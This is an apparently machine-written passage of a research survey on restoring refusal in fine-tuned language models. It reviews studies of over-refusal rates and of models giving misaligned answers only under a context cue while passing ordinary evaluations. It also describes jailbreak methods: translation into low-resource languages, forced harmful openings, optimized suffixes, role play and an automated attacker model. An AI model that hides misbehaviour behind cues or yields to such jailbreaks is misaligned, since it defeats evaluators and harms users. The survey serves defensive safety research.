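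Matching the format helped much less in this follow-up. With one Aegis example for every 100 task examples, rewriting lowered average ASR from 7.5% to 6.1% for Llama-3-8B, from 13.8% to 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 37.8% to 30.1% for Mistral-7B. The drop with BeaverTails was larger, from 59.2% to 20.5% for Llama-3-8B, but it may have little to do with format, because Llama-2-13B did the rewriting and may also have replaced some of the poor responses in that dataset.

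The averages also don't show that rewriting failed on code. Rewriting the Aegis examples raised Mistral's ASR after code training slightly, from 80.7% to 83.3%, and Qwen's from 3.2% to 18.6%. A harmful request recast as a programming exercise may be a poor example of a harmful request, or the rewriting may have gone wrong. Reading a sample of the rewritten examples would be a sensible first check.

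The follow-up does not show whether rewriting safety examples in the task's format helps the model refuse harmful requests in that format. Zhang and colleagues measured ASR with requests from three standard benchmarks and do not describe putting those requests in the task's format. The rewritten examples might help only a little in ordinary chat but a lot inside the template. Testing a model trained on them with something like the math-shaped prompts would show whether they do.

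### Misbehavior that depends on a familiar context

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that, like a template, the subject of a question or the way it is asked can affect whether a model behaves well or badly. The experiments concern emergent misalignment, not the loss of refusal after harmless fine-tuning, but they include counterparts of mixing and realignment that use good examples in place of refusals.

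In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Between 10% and 30% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The team asked eight open-ended questions in two versions, one ordinary and one with a reference to fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. It gave them 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The difference was less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary versions too.

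The second experiment mixed insecure code with helpful answers to ordinary chat prompts. The cue was a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) asking for the answer as a Python string. In the third experiment, the models trained on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 of the chat examples. The table shows the share of misaligned answers across the eight questions, averaged over three training runs.

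| Training data | Model | Ordinary questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

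Nearly all of these models would have passed an ordinary evaluation. But with the coding prompt, the models trained on mixed data gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same prompt. The cue didn't have to be exact. Placing the question in a web-application template or adding that the user was a Python programmer also raised the rate of misaligned answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

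Training on good examples afterwards left a much smaller problem than mixing did. The 0.41% rate is about ten of the 2,400 sampled answers, mainly from two of the eight questions. The two experiments used different amounts of good and bad data, so the comparison does not prove that realignment is generally better than mixing. The result also qualifies the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that a little over a hundred good examples almost eliminated emergent misalignment, because their main test used questions without such cues.

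Dubiński and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing a learned change in the model's general behavior from one that depends on features of the training context. Good examples from a different context mostly reverse the general change. The same distinction fits Lyu and colleagues' math experiment, where direct refusals corrected the model's response to direct requests but helped less with requests that looked like the task.

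The insecure code, however, gave the models bad behavior to associate with the coding context, while harmless task data contains none. In a related experiment with a different cue, models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers even when the prompt resembled their training data. On this evidence, a developer who fine-tunes on ordinary code has little reason to expect malicious answers about unrelated subjects. But the model could learn to answer any request that arrives in the coding format, including harmful ones. The rates in the table can't be used to estimate how often that would happen, because they measure a different failure after a different kind of training.

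The risk probably also extends to models that act through tools. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave chat-style safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Misalignment disappeared from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. This work also measured broad misalignment rather than lost refusal, but a replay set made of chat requests could leave a similar gap when the model is later used as an agent.

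### Repeating the safety test inside the task

These results imply that any test of replay should also run every safety prompt inside the format and context of the task data. For a model trained to summarize customer emails, the tester would send each harmful request once as an ordinary chat message and once with the deployed system prompt and template. A third version would put the request in an email that the model has to process, with an instruction to carry it out. This version matters because the math experiment restored refusal inside the template but not inside the content. The tester should also send harmless requests in all three versions.

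Placing a request inside an email may make it ambiguous, and the starting model's responses to the same prompts will show whether this has happened. The restored fraction can then be calculated separately for each version of the request. If it is near 1 in ordinary chat and much lower inside the task, replay has restored refusal mainly in the format used in the replayed examples. Automated judges' labels also need checking, because a model trained to reply with a single letter may respond to a harmful request with a letter. Such a reply is neither a harmful answer nor a refusal, and counting it as safe would overstate how well replay works.

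When the gap is large, the developer can rewrite part of the replay set in the task's format and train again. The next test should include formats that the new replay set lacks, such as a different template for the same task. Otherwise, it would show only that the model refuses in the formats of the replayed examples.

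## Languages missing from the replay set

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that translating a harmful request into a language with little training data could get GPT-4 to answer it, and other early studies found similar weaknesses. Replaying safety examples in English could leave this weakness in place, because a translated request shares almost no wording with them.

### How well recent models refuse outside English

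Some recent models still have this weakness, but others do not. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 HarmBench requests in English and 59 other languages. A language model translated each request by replacing the harmful words with labeled blanks, translating the rest, and filling the blanks in the new language. Filling the same blanks with harmless words produced harmless prompts with nearly the same wording.

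| Model | ASR in English | Average ASR after translation | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo gave no harmful answers in English but answered 13.7% of the translated requests, while Llama did worse in English than elsewhere. An English score therefore doesn't reliably predict scores in other languages, even before any new fine-tuning. The reported over-refusal rates are probably overestimates, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked.

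### Training in many languages

Neuwinger and colleagues then trained several models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages. They built this data from 2,000 harmful requests in WildGuardMix, a different public collection, and mixed it with general instruction data. After one pass over the mixture, they used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of the model's own responses. The HarmBench test included 16 languages absent from the safety data, so in those languages both the requests and the language were new. The table shows each rate before and after training.

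| Model | ASR, 43 trained languages | ASR, 16 untrained languages | Over-refusal outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |

Llama improved by about 14 points in both groups of languages. Many of the untrained languages have close relatives in the training data, such as Croatian and Serbian for Bosnian, but a relative does not seem necessary. Basque and Georgian have none there, yet Apertus's ASR fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and to 1.3% in Georgian. Apertus improved much less in two African languages, going from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. These smaller gains are not visible in the average over 16 languages.

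ASR also fell on requests involving unfamiliar harms. In another version of the test, the researchers filled the blanks with local groups, events and institutions from each culture. In untrained languages, ASR on these requests fell from 13.7% to 0.1% for Apertus and from 10.5% to 1.3% for Llama.

Over-refusal also transferred unevenly. Llama's over-refusal rate fell slightly in English, from 6.4% to 5.8%, but rose from 0.8% to 10.7% in Basque and from 0.0% to 14.8% in Irish, neither of which was in the training data. Olmo's rate stayed at about 10% in English, while its average in other languages rose sevenfold. A developer who tested only in English would have missed these increases in both models.

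### Training in English alone

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result. They look for chains of neurons in successive layers that contribute to refusals, then train only the weights connected to the English chains, less than 1% of the model. Their main method uses English requests with refusals, plus translations into other languages, but in one comparison they left out the translations. They tested on AdvBench-x (a translated version of AdvBench) and MultiJail (315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages).

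| Model and test | Original model | English only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 3.80% | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 22.79% | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.17% | 23.39% | 8.29% |

According to the last row, English-only training made Qwen less safe, but the baseline is doubtful. Elsewhere the paper gives the original Qwen3-8B an ASR of 14.42% on AdvBench-x and 28.11% on MultiJail. The paper lists slightly different languages for the two sets of averages, but that would not easily make one baseline so much lower and the other so much higher. Perhaps 22.79% and 15.17% are in the wrong columns. Whichever baseline is right, English-only training helped Qwen on AdvBench-x and did little on MultiJail.

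Miao and colleagues report over-refusal only for the full method with translations. On XSTest, which is in English, the rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen. These figures do not measure how English-only training affects refusals of harmless requests in Bengali or Swahili.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested something closer to restoring lost refusals. They started with versions of Llama 8B and 70B from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, and used DPO to teach the models to refuse again. Each training pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. One run used 2,889 English pairs, another used six widely spoken languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese), and a third used those six plus Polish, Czech, Slovak,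 Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The test had 1,400 new requests per language, from the same 14 harm categories as the training data.

The restored fractions below are calculated from the published averages, with the removal of refusal in place of plain fine-tuning.

| Model and test languages | Original | Refusal removed | English only | Six languages | All 12 | Restored fraction, English only |
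|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, six widely spoken | 2.0% | 59.8% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 1.00 |
| 8B, six others | 18.5% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 6.0% | 1.38 |
| 70B, six widely spoken | 1.6% | 67.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.01 |
| 70B, six others | 4.4% | 68.7% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 0.93 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. Their 70B results support this conclusion, since ASR rose from 7.4% to 19.8% in Slovenian and from 2.4% to 13.5% in Slovak after English-only training. Their 8B results don't support it, because English-only training led to a lower ASR in the six smaller languages than training in all 12 languages did, while using one twelfth of the data.

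The retrained 8B model also refused far more often than the original. In Slovenian, the original Llama answered 33.7% of the harmful requests, and the model retrained in English answered 2.1%. Reactivation alone can't explain this, but the comparison is rough because the 8B model without refusals was a community variant that may differ from the original in other ways. Since every training pair favored a refusal, the model may have learned to refuse too readily. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public Llama-3.1-8B model trained on the same dataset and measured an average attack success rate of 0.0% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Without matching results on harmless prompts, it is hard to tell whether that model recognizes harm broadly or refuses indiscriminately.

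### Why the studies disagree

Neuwinger and colleagues did not report a run on English alone, so their results do not directly contradict the poor result for Qwen. Miao and colleagues also ran a version of the many-language experiment, with much the same result. They trained Gemma with one of five languages left out each time and tested it on the missing one. On AdvBench-x, the average ASR was 3.66% before this training and 0.66% after it. On MultiJail it dropped from 10.10% to 3.87%, although Bengali improved less there, from 13.02% to 7.30%. It is still unclear why English alone works better for some models than for others.

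Training on more languages seems to lower the attack success rate (ASR) for only some models. English-only training cut Gemma's ASR by about 69% on both AdvBench-x and MultiJail. Training on every language except the tested one cut it by 82% on AdvBench-x and 62% on MultiJail, which is not clearly better. Using six languages instead of one nearly halved the 70B Llama's ASR in the six smaller European languages, though that run also had six times as much data. The same change slightly raised the 8B Llama's ASR.

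The model appears to matter more. Gemma and Qwen had the same training method and the same two tests, but only Gemma improved substantially on both. Larger models don't always do better, since the larger Llama did worse with English-only training. A model's earlier training in each language may matter, but none of these studies varies it.

One possible reason is the extent to which the languages share a mechanism for refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) compares refusal directions in 14 languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extends the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the English refusal direction made the model comply with nearly every harmful request in these three languages, although it had already complied with most in Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the Belarusian direction worked about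 as well. Removing directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no measurable effect in any language, including their own. English replay could therefore strengthen a mechanism that several languages share, but it may not help in a language whose harmful requests barely activate that mechanism. This could also explain why Krasnodębska and colleagues got the weakest transfer when they trained a model only on Latvian or Lithuanian.

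The measured ASR also depends on the test and the judge. English-only training left Qwen with an ASR of 5.88% on AdvBench-x but 23.39% on MultiJail. Miao and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge, measured an ASR of 49.5% in Bengali and 37.8% in Swahili for the original Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail. Neuwinger and colleagues used a different judge and got an average of 4.3% for the same model on the same test in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Comparing absolute ASRs across these studies is therefore almost meaningless, and only the changes within each study are informative.

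The training methods differ too much to say how much each contributes. Neuwinger and colleagues combined two rounds of training on a very large dataset that included harmless requests, while Miao and colleagues changed a small part of the model. A useful follow-up would train Gemma and Qwen with the same method and the same total number of examples, once in English alone and once spread across several languages. It would then test only languages absent from both runs.

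### When the new task is in another language

The language of the task data also affects in which languages a model loses its refusals. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English instructions and answers into eight languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on one language at a time. They tested each model on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of the task data. Native speakers reviewed the translated test prompts.

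After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Yet training this model in languages other than English generally made it comply with harmful requests less often in English. A developer who tested it only in English could conclude that training in Portuguese had not made it less safe, or had even made it safer.

Training Gemma-3-1B on the Portuguese data raised its compliance from 30.2% to 72.0% in English and from 17.7% to 60.3% in Portuguese. Training Llama-3.2-1B in Hindi raised its compliance from 34.5% to 50.5% in English but lowered it from 23.0% to 13.7% in Hindi. An English test can therefore exaggerate the damage in the task language as well as miss it. These models are very small, and the main runs used unusually strong LoRA updates, but compliance also rose in both Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B with weaker updates.

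Replaying English examples might help least in cases like Gemma-3-4B, where refusals decline mainly in the task language. If the model still refuses the replayed English requests, training on them produces only small gradients and may do little to counteract the change in Portuguese. Hawkins and colleagues did not use replay, so this remains a prediction.

### Using the model's English refusals as a teacher

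A developer can translate the replay set to cover more languages, but writing or checking refusals in each language is expensive. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no written responses and uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy receives a harmful request in, for example, Bengali, together with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student copy receives only the Bengali request and is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

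This resembles distillation replay, except that the student learns to match how the model responds when it is also given the English request. The loss gives extra weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's choice a low probability. These tokens are often the first words of a refusal.

The researchers trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail in ten languages. The table compares the original models with models trained by supervised training on written refusals and by self-distillation on their own responses. The two averages are calculated from the published per-language results. The last column gives accuracy on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test.

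| Model and training | ASR, Arabic and Bengali | ASR, six untrained languages | ASR, Swahili alone | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 12.7% | 28.9% | 69.5% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | 6.4% | 11.5% | 50.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, self-distillation | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 17.5% | 27.0% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised | 6.4% | 25.2% | 96.2% | 59.2% |
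| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 3.8% | 15.2% | 67.6% | 66.8% |

For Llama, self-distillation worked almost as well in untrained languages as in trained ones. Supervised training did much worse in Swahili, but Llama's knowledge score collapsed in that run, which suggests that the training damaged the model, so the comparison may overstate self-distillation's advantage. Self-distillation also depends on a teacher that refuses reliably in English. Once fine-tuning has eroded those refusals, a developer would have to use the starting model as the teacher, much as distillation replay does. Because knowledge tests rarely reveal over-refusal, the developer would still need harmless prompts in each language to check for it.

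### A direct test of English replay

None of the studies above replays English refusals while a model learns a task in another language. Neuwinger, Miao, Qin and their colleagues test safety training on models that have not been damaged by learning a new task. Krasnodębska and colleagues test a form of realignment after refusal has been deliberately removed, and Hawkins and colleagues test harmless fine-tuning without safety data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use replay in a sequence that includes German news summaries, but their safety tests are in English.

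The missing experiment would take fairly little work, because Hawkins and colleagues have released their translated task data and translated safety tests. An experimenter could fine-tune three copies of Gemma-3-4B on the Portuguese data, one without replay, one with English refusals, and one with the same number of refusals divided between English and Portuguese. The tests should cover English, Portuguese and a language absent from all the training data, such as Greek. The experimenter should calculate the restored fraction separately for each language, because an average could hide that English replay restored refusals in English but not in Portuguese. Harmless prompts in all three languages would show whether any improvement came from over-refusal.

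### Separating failure to refuse from failure to understand

A high attack success rate (ASR) in another language doesn't necessarily mean the model gave harmful help. Qin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response was either unsafe or invalid (not a usable answer). With another version of their method, Qwen3-8B still had an ASR of 63.8% in Swahili, but 57.1 points of that came from invalid responses and only 6.7 from unsafe ones. The model reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a proper response in Swahili. Adding more refusals to the replay set would be a poor way to fix that.

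Poor language skills can also make a model look safer than it is. When a judge counts only harmful answers, a model that replies with nonsense gets a low ASR. This may explain why Olmo-3-7B's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training, even though Neuwinger and colleagues' training data included Amharic. The original model may have written Amharic too badly to give harmful help, and the helpful answers in the training data may have improved its Amharic more than its refusals. Reading the responses would show whether this happened.

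A tester should record unsafe answers, refusals and invalid responses separately for every language. They should also pair each harmful prompt with a nearly identical harmless one, as Neuwinger and colleagues did by changing the words that fill a prompt's blanks. If the model answers the harmless prompt sensibly but gives harmful help with the other, it can process the language well enough and has failed to refuse. If it responds to both with nonsense, the tester learns little about replay. A correct answer to an unrelated general-knowledge question is weaker evidence of language ability, because the model may process common vocabulary correctly but not the words that make a particular request harmful.

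When the responses are invalid, the tester can send the same prompts again and ask for a reply in English. A clear English refusal means that the model understood the request but could not write the reply in the original language. If the English reply misreads the request, either the model did not understand the prompt or the translation is bad, so a native speaker should check the prompt before the tester counts the result as a model failure. The tester should also run these steps on the starting model, since replay cannot restore a refusal in a language that the model never understood.

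## Jailbreak attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt built to defeat refusal, whereas rewording or translation can defeat it by accident. One method is role play, in which the prompt sets the harmful request inside a story or gives the model a character who would answer it. In an optimized text attack, a program uses repeated trial to find a string, often meaningless to a human reader, that it adds to the request. With a forced opening, the attacker makes the response begin with words of agreement, and the model continues from there. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages that may each look harmless.

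Many models that refuse almost every direct harmful request still comply with jailbreak prompts, which limits what safety replay can restore. A replayed model could recover every refusal it lost and still be as easy to jailbreak as the starting model. Any resistance beyond the starting model's would be newly learned, and could come from better recognition of harmful requests or only from a habit of refusing prompts that look like attacks.

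### Refusals that depend on the opening words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) report that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. They compared safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models with their base versions. For each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests, they took a harmful answer and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

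A short calculation shows how training can end up there. If h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the tokens of a harmful answer to a request x, the probability of the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by making the model unlikely to start one. Ordinary safety data doesn't change how likely the model is to continue a harmful answer once it has started, because people who write model refusals don't first write half of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation that would be penalized.

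Forcing a response to begin with a refusal also reduces harmful answers from models that have had no safety training. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 16.4% when its response had to begin with "I cannot" and 2.1% when it had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A forced apology like the one Guo and colleagues used can therefore greatly lower ASR even in a model with no refusal training to reactivate.

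An attacker can use the same effect in reverse by supplying the opening of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses nearly all of these requests when it writes its own opening. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful completions 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

Like the original training, replaying plain refusals does not train the model on how to continue a response that begins harmfully. On harmful requests, supervised and distillation replay both train the model only along the text of a stored refusal. Replay would therefore probably restore the opening of the response and have much less effect on what follows, though weight changes can spread in ways that are hard to predict.

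Restoring the first few tokens of a refusal may be enough to pass a test made of direct requests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries while penalizing changes to token probabilities, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. ASR was 3.2% afterward, compared with 23.4% after standard fine-tuning, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1 versus 51.7). A low ASR on direct requests is therefore weak evidence that safety training has affected more than the first few tokens.

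An experimenter can measure how far into an answer a model will still refuse by starting its reply with the first 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer. The test compares the original model, a model fine-tuned without safety examples, and a model fine-tuned with replayed safety examples. If the model trained with replay refuses as often as the original at 0 tokens but much less often at 10, replay has restored refusal only at the start of an answer.

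### Training the model to turn back

Qi and colleagues propose "safety recovery examples", in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal in the usual way. The other half, the context already contained between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model trained to refuse from that point. The training objective was

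L = 0.2 · E[−log P(r | x, h≤k)] + 0.8 · E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

Here r is the refusal, h≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, x′ is a harmless Alpaca instruction, and y′ is the starting model's own response to it. E is the average over examples. The second term preserves the model's ordinary behavior.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training. In the last kind of attack, the attacker keeps the prompt the same and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its tokens, until the model gives a response without a refusal.

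| Attack and test set | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens, HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens, HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized text, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Only the forced openings resemble the training examples. The model also improved on the other two attacks, which shows that training on one kind of attack can protect against another, presumably because all three work by getting the model past its usual opening. The protection was weakest against optimized text, which still succeeded almost one time in five.

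The table compares the trained model with the original, so it doesn't show how much 256 plain refusals would have achieved. The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, though that doesn't rule out over-refusal. With the deeper refusals, the model also lost slightly less safety than the original when the team later fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still made it unsafe.

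A developer could replace some of the plain refusals in a replay set with recovery examples. Qi and colleagues used recovery examples in a separate round of training, so it is unclear how well they work when mixed into the training data for a new task.

### Putting jailbreaks in the training data

An alternative is to train the model on jailbreak prompts. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 responses to each from the model they were about to train. Three automated judges voted on whether each response was harmful, and the share of harmful responses became the prompt's difficulty score.

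About half of the prompts never produced a harmful response, and a handful always did. The remaining 2,388 prompts for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller one had each produced both harmful and safe responses. The researchers paired each of these prompts with one of the model's own safe responses and used LoRA to train on either the hardest half of the pairs or a random half. In two further runs, they alternated the same jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks and paired with helpful answers.

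The table shows ASR on jailbreaks from WildJailbreak (WJ) and from a second collection, WildGuardMix (WG), followed by refusal rates for harmless prompts.

| Model and training data | ASR, WJ | ASR, WG | Refusal, harmless but jailbreak-shaped, WJ | Refusal, harmless but jailbreak-shaped, WG | Refusal, ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
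| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| 8B, random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| 8B, hardest half and harmless | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| 8B, random half and harmless | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
| 3B, original | 20.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| 3B, random half | 0.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
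| 3B, hardest half and harmless | 3.4% | 1.8% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random half and harmless | 6.8% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone cut ASR on WildJailbreak to 1–3%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 14–22% to 74–94%. The surface-cue hypothesis predicts this result. Every elaborate prompt in the training data called for a safe response, so the models learned to refuse elaborate prompts.

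Adding the harmless prompts lowered those refusal rates to between 30% and 72% and raised ASR on WildJailbreak by 2 to 6 points. Part of the original protection must have come from recognizing the shape of the prompt. When the larger model was trained on the random half, ASR had fallen by 8.4 points, and adding the harmless prompts reversed 4.8 of them. With the hardest half, it reversed 3.0 of 9.4 points. Even with the harmless prompts added, the models refused more harmless jailbreak-shaped prompts than they had before training, so some of the remaining protection may also depend on shape.

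The results on WildGuardMix show this more clearly because its jailbreaks come from a different collection. The larger model's ASR there went from 3.2% to 2.9% with the hardest half and rose to 4.4% with the random half. Both results after mixing are still below the 5.0% of a control model trained only on ordinary harmless prompts, but they contradict Gupta and colleagues' statement that ASR after mixing stayed well below the original on all three of their safety tests. Almost all the protection that seemed to transfer to this collection disappeared once training favored distinguishing harmful jailbreaks from harmless ones. The smaller model kept more of its gains.

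In a control run, training the smaller model on ordinary harmless prompts, with no safety examples, lowered its ASR on WildJailbreak from 20.1% to 11.8%, so the jailbreak training may account for only about half of the fall to 1%. The same control raised the larger model's ASR slightly. On ClearHarm, a third test set, harmless training raised both models' ASR, while jailbreak training brought it to almost zero. Each result comes from a single training run.

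In the mixed runs, selecting the hardest jailbreaks lowered ASR on WildJailbreak by about three points more than using the random half did, but refusal of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks was 11 to 19 points higher.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also drew on WildJailbreak, but only the harmless requests in their replay set are written like jailbreaks. If a model learned from this set to answer elaborate prompts, it would be easier to jailbreak after replay. Three of their test sets, which they call jailbreak datasets, consist of direct requests, so they can't show whether this happens. Testing their released method on equal numbers of harmful and harmless WildJailbreak prompts would show whether it does.

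### Attack styles absent from training

Refusing new prompts in a jailbreak style the model was trained on is much easier than refusing prompts in a new style. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, held out both attack styles and topics from training. Their dataset, Egida, combines 2,949 harmful requests with about 20 jailbreak styles. The training half includes nested fiction, distracting side tasks, and requests disguised as code or technical reports or phrased in the past tense. The test half includes a persona with no rules, a teacher scenario, and seven variants of another attack family.

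The training and test halves share no styles or broad topics, but some are closely related. The teacher scenario in the test half belongs to the same attack family as two of the training styles. Bioterrorism counts as a violent crime and is in the training half, while biological weapons are in the test half.

The team used direct preference optimization to train two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models on pairs that each contained a safe response and the model's own unsafe response. The attack success rate on the test half fell by 10% to 30%, apparently in percentage points. In three of the four models, most of the drop came from the first 2,000 pairs. After training, the success rate varied far more between attack styles than between topics, which fits the idea that a new style is further from the training data than a new topic.

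Increasing the number of jailbreak styles in training from 1 to 12 made little difference, while adding more examples helped more. If the models had learned to resist each style separately, variety should have mattered a great deal, so they seem to have learned something more general. This was not a blanket habit of refusing, since three of the four models refused borderline harmless prompts at a fairly stable rate. But those prompts were not written as jailbreaks, and Gupta and colleagues found that over-refusal was worst on harmless prompts written that way. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also relied on a judge that agreed with human raters on 78% of responses, so small differences between styles mean little.

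In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the attacks change in response to the defense. A language model called the Meta-Attacker starts with strategies that GPT-4o extracted from ten research papers. It writes prompts for thousands of harmful goals and trains on the prompts that work. A second model, the Defender, then trains to refuse those successful prompts, with 20,000 ordinary conversations added to keep it helpful. To limit forgetting, the second round of defense training starts from the original Defender instead of the updated one, so the stored attacks act much like a replay set.

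Other researchers had already hardened the original Defender against jailbreaks, but the trained Meta-Attacker still succeeded on 73% of 100 new goals, with eight attempts allowed for each. One round of refusal training for the Defender cut the attacker's success rate to 4%. Further training of the attacker raised the rate to 9%, and a second round of defense lowered it to 7%. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against the final Defender, so 7% probably underestimates the success rate of an attacker that keeps adapting. The attacks they call unseen come from the same attacker whose earlier prompts the Defender had learned to refuse.

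The kinds of attack that worked also changed. Against the original Defender, fiction and role play made up about a quarter of successful strategies. After the first round, their share fell below 5%, and abstract technical language and hypothetical questions together made up nearly half. The Defender had apparently learned to refuse the most common style of attack but remained vulnerable to others. Over-refusal is hard to rule out because the researchers included XSTest, a standard test for it, in the Defender's training data.

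A developer can run a much smaller version of these experiments by replaying safety examples in one role-play wrapper (a fixed story placed around each request) and testing the model on a second wrapper with a similar story. The developer should also put harmless requests in both wrappers. If the model refuses them in the second wrapper too, it has learned to refuse the story.

### Rehearsing reasons as well as refusals

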